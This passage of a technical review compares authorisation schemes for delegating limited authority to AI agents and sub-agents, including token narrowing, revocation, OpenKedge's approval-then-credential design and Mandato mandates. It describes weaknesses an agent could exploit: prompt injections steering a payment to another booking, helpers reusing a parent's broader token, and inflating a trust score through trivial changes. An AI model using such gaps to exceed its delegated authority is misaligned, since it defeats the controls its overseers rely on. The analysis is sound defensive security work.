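Let P(T) be the set of requests that token T permits. Let T₀ be the customer's root token, T₁ the token derived from it, T₂ the token derived from T₁, and so on. Correct narrowing means:

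```
P(Tₖ₊₁) ⊆ P(Tₖ)   for every k
```

We can prove by induction that every token stays within the root grant, however long the chain is. P(T₀) is within itself. If P(Tₖ) is within P(T₀), then so is P(Tₖ₊₁), because it is within P(Tₖ).

Checking a token only against its parent token can miss an error earlier in the chain. Suppose a faulty component gives a helper a token that allows the action CancelBooking, which a7's token doesn't list, and the helper then obtains a token with the same action for a second helper. The second helper's token is no broader than the first helper's, so a check of that pair succeeds.

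Sato describes this attack and requires the component to validate the signature on every entry in the token's delegation chain. According to the draft, this lets a verifier compare the last token with the root's actions. But each entry contains only the issuer, the recipient, the token's identifier, the time and a signature, so valid entries show who issued each token but not what it permitted. The root's entry may even have the marker `human_issued` instead of a signature.

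Step 9 of the token checks retrieves only the immediate parent. To satisfy the proof's condition, a component has to fetch every token named in the chain and compare each neighbouring pair.

### Permissions that the seven rules miss

Sato's general rule is that a child may not have any authority its parent lacks. But code that implements the seven rules one at a time would accept some children that break the general rule.

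One such child token sets `zone_b_write` to true although a7's token sets it to false. None of the seven rules mentions the two attachment flags, so the helper could attach a forged passport scan if a Cedar policy allowed it. Sato evidently meant the rules to cover the flags, because the notes on the draft's sample child token list `zone_b_read` among the things the child narrows.

Another child token includes ProcessPayment but leaves out `permitted_states`. The rule on states applies only if the child lists some, and a token without a list is valid in every state. Agent a7 may pay only while the booking is in PAYMENT_PENDING, but its sub-agent would pass the token's state check at any time. The `pay-pending` policy would still refuse a second payment because it also checks the booking's state, but a policy without that check would not refuse it.

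Omitting `permitted_phases` has the same effect. A missing `sub_agent_scope` is treated as RESTRICT, which is broader than a parent's NONE. A child without a mission reference is not subject to the mission check.

The remedy is to fill in the default values first and compare afterwards. In Python, with the tokens as dictionaries, the comparison could be:

```
RANK = {"NONE": 0, "RESTRICT": 1, "INHERIT": 2}

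def no_broader(child, parent, all_states, all_phases):
    def states(t):  return set(t.get("permitted_states", all_states))
    def phases(t):  return set(t.get("permitted_phases", all_phases))
    def flag(t, f): return t.get(f, False)
    def rank(t):    return RANK[t.get("sub_agent_scope", "RESTRICT")]
    def consent(t, f):
        return set(t.get("consent_scope", {}).get(f, []))

    return (
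        child["so_id"] == parent["so_id"]
        and set(child["cedar_actions"]) <= set(parent["cedar_actions"])
        and states(child) <= states(parent)
        and phases(child) <= phases(parent)
        and child["exp"] <= parent["exp"]
        and child["mandate_ceiling"] <= parent["mandate_ceiling"]
        and rank(child) <= rank(parent)
        # checks beyond the seven rules
        and flag(child, "zone_b_read") <= flag(parent, "zone_b_read")
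        and flag(child, "zone_b_write") <= flag(parent, "zone_b_write")
        and consent(child, "purpose_codes")
            <= consent(parent, "purpose_codes")
        and consent(child, "data_categories")
            <= consent(parent, "data_categories")
        and parent.get("mission_ref") in (None, child.get("mission_ref"))
    )
```

`<=` means "is a subset of" when it compares sets. When it compares flags, it fails only if the child's flag is true and the parent's is false. The child with `zone_b_write` fails that comparison. The child without a list of states fails because it defaults to the full list, which isn't a subset of PAYMENT_PENDING alone. A complete version would also compare the two consents' expiry dates.

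A company needs to decide separately whether a child token may have a different audience from its parent. Sato lets the issuing component address the child token to a different component, which may be less well protected than the one the customer chose. A company that doesn't need this can require the two audiences to match.

The component should run the comparison both when it issues a child token and when an agent presents one. For the attachment flags, the comparison at issuance matters more, because the thirteen token checks don't cover requests to read or attach files.

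### Tokens that agents narrow themselves

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) removes the issuing component from this process. It is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 17 December 2026. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which has a reference implementation.

An authorisation server, the part of OAuth that issues tokens, gives a7 a root token containing a7's public key. To make a token for the helper, a7 writes the new claims, inserts the helper's public key and signs the result with its own private key. It doesn't need to contact the server. The helper later presents both tokens, and the enforcement component checks that:

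1. the root token has a valid signature from an issuer the component already trusts;
2. the key named in a7's token signed the helper's token;
3. the helper's token contains a hash of a7's token;
4. the helper's token is one step deeper in the chain, within the depth limit, and expires no later than a7's;
5. the helper's token permits nothing that a7's does not;
6. the request fits the helper's token;
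7. the helper has signed a fresh proof that names the tool and its exact arguments.

In a longer chain, the component repeats checks 2 to 5 for every neighbouring pair. It therefore verifies the induction proof's condition on every request, without trusting an earlier check. It needs only the root issuer's public key and no network connection.

The hash in check 3 is necessary even with the signature, because a7 could hold two tokens that both allow it to read booking 17's attachments, one for the payment and one for a later audit. Both name the same key, so without the hash, the helper could attach its token to either. If somebody then cancelled the payment job, the helper could present its token as part of the audit.

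#### Limits on arguments

An Attenuating Authorization Token lists the tools an agent may call and a constraint for each argument. For booking 17, a7's list could be:

```
"tools": {
  "pay_booking": {
    "booking": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "17" },
    "amount":  { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 250 },
    "payee":   { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "marina" }
  },
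  "read_attachment": {
    "booking": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "17" },
    "file":    { "constraint_type": "one_of",
                 "values": ["passport", "confirmation"] }
  }
}
```

The helper's token would leave out `pay_booking` and restrict `file` to the passport and the confirmation, or just one of them. The Mandate JWT can't distinguish between attachments this way, and it has no standard field for the amount or the payee. With argument restrictions like these, a payment to an attacker's account fails the token check, provided the tool actually pays the account named in the argument.

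If a tool has any constraints, a request must contain exactly the arguments the token lists. A child token must keep its parent's argument names, so a7 can't widen the helper's authority by dropping a constraint. This avoids the problem with `permitted_states` in the Mandate JWT. If a7's token had no constraints on a tool, the child token could add some.

Niyikiza lists which kinds of constraint may replace which others, and the component must refuse any other replacement. For instance, a range of 0 to 100 may replace 0 to 250, and an exact value may replace a list that contains it. Some harmless changes fail as a result. If a7 may read every file except the health declaration, it can't derive a token for the passport alone, because the draft doesn't allow an exact value to replace an exclusion. An issuer can avoid this by wrapping the exclusion in an `all` constraint, to which a child token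 may add conditions.

These comparison rules are the newest part of the design. Tenuo has searched for counterexamples with a model checker and found none in cases with up to eight constraints and eight values. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove the rules correct for larger cases.

The issuer can also limit the depth of the chain. With a maximum depth of 1, a7 can appoint a helper but the helper can't appoint another. The Mandate JWT has no such limit. Niyikiza warns against setting the limit too low, since agents that can't derive a narrower token may end up sharing a broad one.

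The tokens contain nothing about the booking's state and don't limit how often an agent may call a tool. An agent could sign ten separate proofs and request ten payments of 240 euros. A Cedar policy that reads the current state would still have to stop the second request. The draft also has no claim for the person behind the job, although the Mandate JWT requires one.

*Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), an Internet-Draft from September, takes a similar approach, and its text describes the two designs as intended to converge.

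### Delegation as a stored record

Phil Windley's *Delegation as Data* (2026) describes a demonstration built on the OpenClaw agent framework, with Cedar as the decision point. Before the main agent starts a sub-agent, it creates a record of what the sub-agent may do, which can include permitted actions, restrictions on file paths or commands, and a time limit. The system links this record to the sub-agent's session.

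For each request, the enforcement point finds the record and checks that it hasn't expired and that it includes the requested action. It then copies the record's contents into the context and calls Cedar with a principal of type SubAgent. The enforcement point has to check the expiry itself because Cedar has no access to a clock.

Adapted to booking 17, a policy for the helper could be:

```
permit (
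  principal is SubAgent,
  action == Action::"ReadAttachment",
  resource is Booking
)
when {
  context.isDelegated &&
  context.delegatedActions.contains("ReadAttachment") &&
  context.delegatedBooking == resource
};
```

The same policy works for every helper and booking. Only the record changes, so no program has to generate policies at runtime, and text written by an agent never becomes part of a policy. The separate principal type keeps rules written for full agents from accidentally applying to their helpers. If the enforcement point omits a context value, the policy does not permit the request.

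According to Windley, an agent can't delegate authority it doesn't have. But none of the enforcement steps compares the record with the main agent's own permissions, so a builder has to add that check. One way is to call Cedar twice, once with the helper as the principal and once with a7, and require Allow both times. The second call also means the helper loses access as soon as a7 does.

The demonstration does not settle whether a7 should have delegated the task. Windley notes that regulated businesses may want a person to approve some delegations. The design also works only where a single decision point governs both agents. A hotel with its own enforcement component couldn't read the travel company's record, but it could verify a signed token.

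### Comparing two Cedar policies

A token can also contain Cedar policies. *PEDIGREE* (Rampalli, 2026) calls the policies in an agent's token its mandate. The operator has separate policies for all agents, called the ceiling, and an action goes ahead only if both the mandate and the ceiling permit it. This resembles the SOOS rule that the token and the policy must both allow a request. The draft's stated expiry date was 27 October 2026.

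When an agent derives a child token, the child's mandate may permit an action on a resource only if the parent's does. Comparing lists is not enough to check this, because two policies can look different and permit the same requests. Rampalli therefore requires a proof from software that analyses Cedar policies.

The draft's definition of narrowing covers every action and resource but leaves out the context, such as the payment amount. If a parent permits payments up to 250 euros and a child permits up to 900, both allow ProcessPayment on booking 17 for some amounts. The analysis must also cover every possible amount to detect that the child's limit is higher.

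Rampalli also wants to prevent a "parent-swap", in which an attacker replaces a token's parent with one from another chain. The draft's defence is to verify every parent's signature again, but this alone would not detect the swap, because a genuine token from another chain also has a valid signature. The child's signature covers the parent's identifier, and this prevents the swap. Attenuating Authorization Tokens uses the hash of the parent for the same purpose.

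### Revocation and its delay

If the customer cancels the trip at 10:03, a7 and its helper may still hold tokens that look valid. In SOOS, each enforcement component keeps a registry of revoked token identifiers and checks it before accepting a token. When somebody revokes a7's token, the component adds that token's identifier to the registry, then marks every token derived from it as revoked. It logs each revoked token, suspends any session using one, and sends a person a request to terminate that session.

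To carry out this cascade, the component needs a complete tree of which token came from which. It can build one because agents can't create child tokens by themselves.

Revision 04 of the token draft added a second safeguard. When the helper presents its token, the component must now recheck the parent's signature and look up the parent in the registry, whereas earlier revisions let the component rely on a stored copy of the parent. If the cascade worked, the component will already have refused the helper's token at step 5. The new check helps if the cascade missed a child, for example because the component issued the child just as somebody revoked the parent.

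Sato also gives stolen signing keys as a reason for the change. Rechecking a signature doesn't reveal that the key was stolen, because a signature made with a stolen key is still mathematically valid. The check fails only after somebody removes the key from the component's list of trusted keys.

Both lookups use the component's own registry. If the customer revokes a7's token at one component and the helper's token is addressed to another, the second component may not have received the revocation yet and can still accept the helper's token. Checking the parent "live" doesn't help, since that check uses the same out-of-date registry. Sato lists this as a known open issue and leaves the solution to a later document.

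#### A timeline for booking 17

Suppose a7's authority runs from 10:00 to 10:10, the helper receives its own authority at 10:02, and the customer cancels at 10:03. A revocation message takes two minutes to travel between components.

| Time | What changes |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | The component that records the revocation refuses the helper's Mandate JWT. In Windley's design, deleting the record has the same effect. |
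| 10:04 | An Attenuating Authorization Token with a two-minute life expires. |
| 10:05 | A second SOOS component receives the revocation and starts refusing the helper. |
| 10:10 | An Attenuating Authorization Token that lasts as long as a7's expires. |

If a token expires at time *e*, somebody revokes it at time *t* and the revocation takes *d* to arrive, the helper can keep using the token for the shorter of *e* − *t* and *d*. Revocation therefore helps little when a token has one minute left, but a great deal with the 24-hour root token in Sato's sample. Without revocation, a token cancelled at a random moment stays usable for half its lifetime on average, which is five minutes for a ten-minute token and one minute for a two-minute token.

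Short-lived tokens need frequent renewal. A helper that works for an hour on two-minute tokens needs thirty. In SOOS, the component would have to issue each one and add it to the booking's log. With offline derivation, a7 can make all thirty without a network connection.

Renewal weakens the protection, because a7 can renew the helper's token even after the customer has cancelled. The token's two-minute life stops a misbehaving helper at 10:04 only if a7 stops renewing it. If an attacker controls a7, the helper can continue until a7's own token expires at 10:10. Niyikiza therefore advises that a root token should last no longer than the whole task, and a token for a single tool call no longer than that call.

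#### What offline derivation gives up

Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the specification and describes this as the tradeoff for checking tokens without contacting a server. A company could add its own registry of revoked tokens. Because the helper presents the whole chain, the component could look up every identifier in it and refuse the request if the registry listed a7's token as revoked. The registry wouldn't need to track which tokens were derived from a7's. Agents could still derive tokens offline, but the component would need an up-to-date revocation list to check them.

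Cancelling only the helper's token is harder. The issuer has no record of the token, and until the helper uses it, perhaps only a7 and the helper have its identifier. A company that suspects the helper may have to revoke a7's token, which also stops the payment.

Neil Madden raised another concern on the IETF's OAuth mailing list. With macaroons, an older kind of token, adding a restriction removes the key needed to use the less restricted version, but Niyikiza's parent token remains valid after a7 derives a child from it. Madden asked what would stop the helper from presenting a7's broader token.

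Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that the helper would need a7's private key, and that a7 has to keep its own authority to continue working or appoint other helpers. This answers the concern as long as the two agents keep separate keys. If they run in the same process and the helper can read a7's key, the helper can sign a request under a7's token and make the payment.

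## OpenKedge: approve the change first, then issue the credential

If a token is issued before it is needed, somebody has to limit it, narrow it for helpers and cancel it when plans change. Under *OpenKedge*, which Jun He and Deying Yu published in April 2026, agent a7 instead starts with no power over any booking. It proposes a payment, and the system creates a credential only after approving that payment.

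He and Yu built a prototype called Riftront, which uses Cedar to control the operating status of physical businesses, such as whether a shop is open. They also connected the design to Amazon Web Services (AWS). In one example, an agent tries to delete a server that looks unused, although other programs depend on it. If the agent used an ordinary service account, AWS would check that the account may delete servers and then delete the server.

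### From proposal to credential

The payment for booking 17 would go through six stages:

1. Agent a7 submits an intent proposal, a structured description of the change it wants. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), a companion paper, gives a proposal four fields: the action, the target, the parameters and a justification. Here the parameters are 240 euros and the hotel.
2. The system gathers the context, including the booking's state, the supplier on record and the time of the last change by a person.
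3. Cedar evaluates the request. The system turns Allow into an approval and Deny into a rejection, and sends the proposal to a person if an annotation on the rule calls for it.
4. The system turns an approved proposal into an execution contract.
5. It creates a task-oriented identity, a temporary credential with the same limits as the contract.
6. The payment runs under that identity, and the system records the result.

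The contract has three fields, shown here with invented values for booking 17:

```
C = (a, R, T)

a   permitted action      ProcessPayment
R   permitted resources   Booking 17
T   expiry                10:05
```

On AWS, the credential comes from the Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary logins. The system attaches a policy that restricts the login to the approved action on one server. If the agent tries to delete another server, AWS itself rejects the request. A payment service would need a similar way to restrict credentials. If the bank offers only one all-purpose key for the company's account, the company has to put its own program in front of the bank to enforce the contract.

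OpenKedge is unclear about who holds the credential. In one passage the execution engine assumes the new identity, but in the AWS example the agent receives it. The engine is the safer choice because an agent that reads a planted instruction after the approval could misuse a credential it holds.

Every stage adds an event to a log called the Intent-to-Execution Evidence Chain. Each event contains the proposal, context, timestamp and result. Cryptographic hashes link the events so that an auditor can detect later tampering. The auditor can also see why the system allowed a payment. AWS's usual log, CloudTrail, records the individual calls but not the reasons.

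The system works out each object's current state by replaying this log. If a clerk cancels booking 17 directly in another database, the replay still gives PAYMENT_PENDING. The replayed state is therefore reliable only if every change goes through the control system, an assumption He and Yu state explicitly in the companion paper.

He and Yu also claim that the system permits an execution only if it produces a verifiable log entry. This can't be literally true of the entry that records the result, because the system can record the bank's confirmation only after the bank has paid.

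### A recent change by a person

OpenKedge's rule about recent changes by a person, which came up earlier, protects people's decisions from agents. Adapted to payments, it could be:

```
@id("recent-human-change")
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"ProcessPayment",
  resource is Booking
)
when {
  context.seconds_since_human_change < 3600 &&
  context.trust_score.lessThan(decimal("0.8"))
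};
```

The version printed in the paper compares the score directly with 0.8, which Cedar can't parse, so the one above uses the decimal type.

Suppose the customer changed the dates of booking 17 at 9:33. The result depends on when a7 proposes the payment and on its score:

| Time of proposal | Seconds since the change | Score of 0.6 | Score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | 1,800 | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
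| 10:43 | 4,200 | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

Another policy must still permit the payment in the three cases that the rule doesn't forbid. Both comparisons are strict, so the rule doesn't apply at exactly 3,600 seconds or a score of exactly 0.8.

A one-hour wait is too short for some decisions. If a shop owner marks the shop as closed for a two-week holiday, this rule lets an agent with a score of 0.6 mark it as open after an hour, and lets an agent with a score of 0.9 do so immediately. A rule that checked how long the owner meant the closure to last would protect the decision better.

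A new agent has no record from which to calculate a trust score. If the system leaves the score out, Cedar skips the forbid rule, so the rule meant for agents with little trust doesn't apply to the new agent. Giving every new agent a score of 0 avoids this.

#### Where the trust score comes from

OpenKedge describes the score as a continuously updated measure of performance between 0 and 1. It doesn't give a formula or a starting value, or specify who records the results used to calculate the score. Those choices determine who can influence it. If each successful change raises the score, an agent can earn a high score through many trivial changes and then rely on that score when proposing an important one.

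The score also reflects past behavior, so an agent that earned 0.9 over six months still has 0.9 just after it reads a planted instruction. This gives attackers good reason to target the most trusted agents.

When two proposals conflict, the system also uses trust to choose between them:

```
Priority = α × Authority + β × Trust
```

Authority depends on the actor's role, and α and β are weights that the builder sets. Proposals that are too old drop out, and an exact tie goes to a person. Suppose people have an authority of 2 and agents have 1, with α = 1 and β = 3. A person with a trust score of 0.5 gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, while an agent with 0.9 gets 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, so the agent wins. Trust scores can differ by at most 1, so people are certain to win only if α times the difference in authority is greater than β. The paper gives no values for the weights, so a builder who wants people to always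 win has to check that their own values meet this condition.

### A credential for the wrong booking

In the SOOS drafts, a7 holds a token for booking 17 from 10:00, although it can't pay until Cedar also allows the payment. With OpenKedge, a7 has no credential to steal until the system approves the payment. If the customer cancels at 10:02, there is no credential to revoke. A proposal at 10:03 fails because the booking is no longer pending, so the system never creates a credential.

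The Mandate JWT limits what a7 may request, whereas OpenKedge's credential limits what can happen after a request succeeds. The credential's limit is useful when the program that carries out the change is faulty or controlled by an attacker. A SOOS component makes the change with its own powers, so the agent's token doesn't limit what a faulty component can do.

However, the contract contains no evidence that anyone entrusted a7 with booking 17. Suppose the hotel's email contains a planted instruction, and a7 proposes a payment of 240 euros for booking 18. The `pay-pending` policy isn't limited to one booking, so Cedar allows the payment if the payee is also correct. The system then creates a credential that works only for booking 18, as the attacker wanted. The credential's narrow scope doesn't prevent the attack, because the system took that scope from the agent's proposal.

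He and Yu assume that prompt injections will succeed and rely on the contract to limit the damage. The contract can block any action beyond the approved proposal, but a harmful proposal that satisfies the policies still gets a valid credential. To protect booking 18, the company could store the customer's instruction and add a policy that checks proposals against it, or require a mandate token with each proposal.

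### Between approval and payment

The contract prevents anyone from using the credential on another booking or after 10:05. He and Yu address several remaining gaps in later papers.

#### Changed details

The contract's three fields don't include the amount or the payee. After the system approves 240 euros for the hotel, whoever holds the credential could pay 2,400 euros to someone else, since the action and the booking would be unchanged.

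*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how an approval becomes a signed certificate, and *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the broker, a program that checks the certificate before making the change. In this design, the contract also includes the exact parameters, further constraints and a risk level. The broker compares the request with the certificate before creating the credential, which the agent never holds.

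A cloud platform can't always enforce such details. AWS can restrict a credential to opening ports on one firewall group, but may not be able to limit it to port 443. OpenKedge sends such calls through a proxy that checks their contents. If neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce a limit, the broker refuses to create the credential. For booking 17, the proxy would compare the amount and account number in the bank instruction with those in the approved proposal.

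#### Changed facts

The customer might cancel at 10:03:20, twenty seconds after the approval. The contract's expiry time limits how old an approval can be, but this one would still be valid for more than a minute and a half.

The broker therefore reads the live state again and refuses the request if it differs by more than a set tolerance from the facts on which the approval was based. With no tolerance, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload with many simultaneous changes. Even a new description or tag on an AWS resource counted as a difference. A payment check should compare only the facts that matter to the payment, such as the booking's state and supplier. Otherwise, a corrected spelling in the notes could block the payment.

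Some of those facts may be outside the booking system, where a lock on the booking has no effect. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies after reading a vendor's certificate. The issuer withdraws the certificate while the agent is still reasoning, but the file hasn't changed, so a hash check still passes. The strict solution is to keep every fact the agent used unchanged until the database has saved the order. A weaker solution lets facts change but checks the finished order against all the current facts, which the system keeps unchanged during the save.

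Even after a second check, a gap can remain between checking a condition and making the change. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), the latest design in the series, grades this gap on three levels. At level A, the target checks the condition and makes the change in a single step. At level B, the system checks just before it sends the request, so the facts can still change before the request arrives. At level C, the system only observes the result afterwards. A bank doesn't know whether a customer has cancelled a trip, so the booking check before a bank payment can reach level B at best.

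#### Repeated use

The original contract doesn't limit the number of uses. This matters little for deleting a server, which can happen only once, but repeating a payment doubles the cost. The expiry time may not prevent repeated use either, because STS credentials last at least 15 minutes. If the contract expires after two minutes, the credentials remain valid for another thirteen unless a program in front of AWS enforces the earlier expiry.

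In KedgeFlow, each approval comes with a single-use allowance. The gateway, the program that makes the change, marks the allowance as used in a shared database before it contacts the target. If two requests with the same approval arrive at the same time, only one can succeed.

Two agents can obtain separate approvals for the same payment. OpenKedge checks proposals for conflicts, which it defines as incompatible claims about the same object. Two proposals to move booking 17 to PAYMENT_PROCESSED are compatible, so they may not count as a conflict. If both arrive before the log contains the first payment, Cedar allows both. He and Yu acknowledge that KedgeFlow doesn't recognise two allowances for the same piece of business as duplicates, and they rely on the approval system not to issue both.

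Agents working on different objects can also cause trouble together. Suppose a service has three servers and needs two of them running to stay available. One agent gets approval to shut down the first server and another gets approval to shut down the second. Each approval is reasonable by itself, but together they leave only one server running. Single-use allowances don't prevent this, and KedgeFlow doesn't yet include the shared reservations that would.

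#### Cancelled approvals and lost replies

The broker uses one global counter to cancel approvals. Each certificate includes the counter's value from when it was issued, and the broker refuses the certificate if the counter has since changed. In tests, cancellations took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. If the broker can't reach the service that keeps the counter, it refuses all requests once its stored copy is five seconds old.

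The counter is simple, but changing it cancels every outstanding approval. A company that used it to stop the payment for booking 17 would also stop everyone else's approved payments. KedgeFlow's prototype can't cancel an individual approval either.

If the bank's reply gets lost, the gateway can't determine whether the payment went through. KedgeFlow records the result as unknown and keeps the allowance marked as used, so the agent can't just try again. Somebody has to get reliable evidence from the bank before the system may approve another attempt. This avoids paying twice, but the hotel may have to wait if the first payment failed.

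### The evaluation

*OpenKedge* tests its prototype in simulated scenarios. In one, a person and an agent proposed opposite states for the same object, and the system rejected the agent's proposal. When agents with equal authority competed, it chose the most recent proposal from the most trusted agent. In two AWS scenarios, the system blocked an attempt to delete a server that other programs depended on and an attempt to shrink a group of servers at peak traffic.

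In a separate test, several actors submitted 10,000 proposals to change shared objects. Repeated runs produced identical contracts, logs and final states. Policy evaluation took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system worked out the current state in under 30 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Throughput peaked at 3,200 changes per second.

Cedar probably accounts for very little of the 11 milliseconds, since its decisions took microseconds in its developers' benchmark. That figure also seems to exclude creating the credential. When He and Yu later measured that step for the broker, STS took a median of 46.7 milliseconds and started rejecting requests beyond 240 per second. A system that needed a new STS credential for each change could not reach 3,200 changes per second under that limit.

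The paper compares OpenKedge with other systems only in a table of features, and doesn't report how many unsafe proposals it tested. It doesn't test what happens when somebody manipulates a trust score or changes an amount after approval. It includes a theorem that every change in the log is valid, free of conflicts and eventually carried out, but the theorem assumes three conditions that nearly restate its conclusion. The paper doesn't prove that Riftront meets those conditions.

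In the companion paper, He and Yu tested 10,000 simulated proposals, of which 2,500 were unsafe. Policies blocked 93% of the unsafe ones. A second check, which compares the agent's justification with the facts, caught the other 7%. For example, it rejects a proposal to shut down a server for heavy load if the server is only 15% busy. All 7,500 legitimate proposals went through, and the median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. That version used Open Policy Agent instead of Cedar, so the result supports the general approach but is only weak evidence about Cedar rules. An agent that can see the measurements used in the second check could invent a justification that matches them.

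*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) provides better evidence for creating the credential after approval, because it includes baselines. Its system adds a group of independent evaluators that vote on each proposal. He and Yu ran 10,000 synthetic requests, 2,400 of them unsafe, through this system and two simpler ones. Both simpler systems gave agents permanent credentials, but the second also checked policies before each action.

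| | Permanent credentials | Policy check only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or sent to a person | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| Misuse after approval refused | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average number of resources within reach | 450 | 450 | 1 |

The second row covers 300 attempts to use an approval for a different action, for a different resource or after it had expired. When He and Yu removed the temporary credential from the full system, all 300 became possible again. A policy check before the action can't stop such misuse if the agent still has a powerful login afterwards.

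The policy-only system let through 336 unsafe requests. He and Yu attribute these to outdated or missing information, but their list of 2,400 unsafe requests includes the 300 cases of misuse, and the policy-only system refused none of those. If both counts are right, misuse accounts for 300 of the 336, and outdated or missing information for at most 36. The temporary credential would then explain most of the full system's advantage, and the voting much less.

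None of the 300 attempts changed only the amount or another parameter. KedgeFlow's tests do cover this case, and its gateway refused altered parameters before using up the allowance. In 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 allowances, exactly one attempt per allowance succeeded. When 32 identical calls reached the gateway together, the target changed once.

These tests ran on one computer with a simulated target, and a small script replaced the approval system. In one test, He and Yu deliberately made the approval rule too lenient. The gateway received a valid approval for a harmful action and carried it out.

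## Mandato: putting the rules inside the signed mandate

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) puts the amount and the payee into the document that the customer signs. The Mandate JWT has no field for an amount, and OpenKedge's original contract leaves out both. In *Mandato*, a mandate lists the tools an agent may call, the values it may pass to them and how much it may spend in total. The design doesn't use Cedar.

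Mandato covers calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to find and use outside tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it expects (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Mandato's enforcement component is a proxy that looks like the tool server to the agent. The real servers accept only connections authenticated with the proxy's cryptographic identity, so the agent can't bypass the proxy. Neither the agent nor the servers need new code.

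### The mandate and its grants

A mandate has eight parts:

```
M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ)

id   unique identifier
P    principal, the person or organisation giving authority
A    agent, identified by its key, deployment and model version
Σ    scope, a set of grants
Γ    conditions, such as the time of day or a stated purpose
V    period of validity
D    rules for passing authority to other agents
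σ    the principal's signature over everything above
```

In Italian civil law, a *mandato* is a contract under which one person acts on behalf of another. Racioppi borrowed the name and structure so that lawyers and auditors would recognise what they were signing. Racioppi accepts, however, that scholars and courts have not yet confirmed this legal reading.

Each grant in the scope has four parts:

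```
g = (τ, Π, κ, q)

τ    the tool
Π    constraints on the tool's arguments
κ    oversight class: auto, confirm or forbid
q    quota (optional)
```

A call under an `auto` grant runs immediately. Under a `confirm` grant, it waits for a person, who sees the call next to the clause of the mandate that covers it. A `forbid` grant is for calls that the proxy should refuse and log.

A grant matches a call if the signatures are valid, the call falls within the mandate's period and conditions, the tool is the right one, every constraint holds and the quota isn't exhausted. The proxy then decides:

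```
PERMIT     if a matching grant has class auto
ESCALATE   if a matching grant has class confirm
DENY       otherwise
```

If this rule is read from top to bottom, `forbid` grants have no effect. Suppose one grant lets agent a7 pay any supplier up to 250 euros and another forbids payments to a supplier under investigation. A payment of 200 euros to that supplier matches both grants, so the proxy permits it. Cedar would deny it because `forbid` overrides `permit`. Overlapping `confirm` grants have the same weakness. If payments up to 250 euros are `auto` and payments above 100 euros are `confirm`, a payment of 150 euros goes through without a person confirming it.

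Checking for a matching `forbid` first would fix the supplier example, but a7 could then give a sub-agent more freedom than it has itself. A sub-agent's mandate may contain any subset of its parent's grants, so a7 could leave out the `forbid`. To prevent this, the proxy would have to apply the `forbid` grants of every mandate in the chain.

The matching rule also doesn't mention proof that the caller holds the agent's key. One condition can tie a mandate to sessions opened by a named client, but the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. A builder using the new version would need to check the agent's key on each call.

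### A deliberately small language

A constraint can require an argument to be present, be absent, equal a value, belong to a list, fall within a numeric range or start with certain characters. The last check is allowed only for validated identifiers. Racioppi kept the language this small so that the proxy can evaluate each constraint in constant time and explain the result in one line. A richer language could turn the mandate into a program that nobody can audit.

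The drawback is that a constraint can't look anything up. A mandate can require the payee to be `marina`, but not whichever supplier the booking system has on record. It also can't check that the booking is still in PAYMENT_PENDING, because the booking's state isn't an argument of the call. Racioppi plans to record which rules pilot customers can't express and to extend the language only in deliberate, versioned steps.

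Tool names need similar care because a server's tools may change over time, as the Model Context Protocol documentation notes. Suppose a grant covers every tool whose name starts with `pay_`, and the server later adds `pay_any_account`. If the proxy matched the pattern at each call, the old mandate would cover a tool that didn't exist when the customer signed.

Mandato instead compares a family of tools with the server's list once, when it binds the mandate, and the grant covers only the tools it finds then. The paper doesn't specify whether binding happens before or after signing, but it should happen before, so that the signature covers the actual list. Binding offers no protection if the server keeps the name `pay_booking` but changes what the tool does.

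### Booking 17: 240 euros, then 20

The paper defines the fields but doesn't include a sample mandate. With invented field names, one for booking 17 could be:

```
{
  "id": "mandate-17",
  "principal": "hp-58",
  "agent": "a7",
  "scope": [
    {
      "tool": "pay_booking",
      "constraints": {
        "booking": { "equals": "17" },
        "payee":   { "equals": "marina" },
        "amount":  { "min": 1, "max": 250 }
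      },
      "oversight": "auto",
      "quota": { "total_of": "amount", "max": 250 }
    },
    {
      "tool": "read_attachment",
      "constraints": {
        "booking": { "equals": "17" },
        "file":    { "equals": "passport" }
      },
      "oversight": "auto"
    }
  ],
  "conditions": { "purpose": "settle booking 17" },
  "valid": {
    "from":  "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
    "until": "2026-12-01T10:10:00Z"
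  },
  "delegation": { "max_depth": 0 },
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The number 250 appears twice because the constraint limits each payment and the quota limits their sum. The minimum of 1 rules out negative payments, such as −100 euros, which could lower the running total.

Agent a7 pays 240 euros at 10:03 and tries to pay another 20 at 10:05:

| Check | 240 euros | 20 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Booking and payee match | Yes | Yes |
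| Amount is between 1 and 250 | Yes | Yes |
| Total of earlier payments | 0 | 240 |
| Total including this payment | 240 | 260 |
| Decision | Permit | Deny |

This assumes that the proxy adds the new amount before comparing the total with the limit. Racioppi requires only that the quota is "not exhausted", and 10 euros remain after the 240-euro payment, so a literal implementation could permit the 20-euro payment too. In the worst case, an agent could spend 249 euros and then another 250.

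AP2, a protocol for agent payments that Google helped develop, avoids the ambiguity. Its *Payment Mandate* also separates the limit on each payment from the total budget, and requires that the new amount plus all earlier amounts not exceed the budget.

The quota caps the customer's loss, but the proxy can't use it to check whether the booking is already paid. If booking 17 had cost 120 euros, a7 could have paid for it twice and stayed within the limit. The SOOS token and `pay-pending` would both block the second payment because the booking would no longer be in PAYMENT_PENDING. In Mandato, the customer could add a quota of one call, or the payment tool could check the booking's state.

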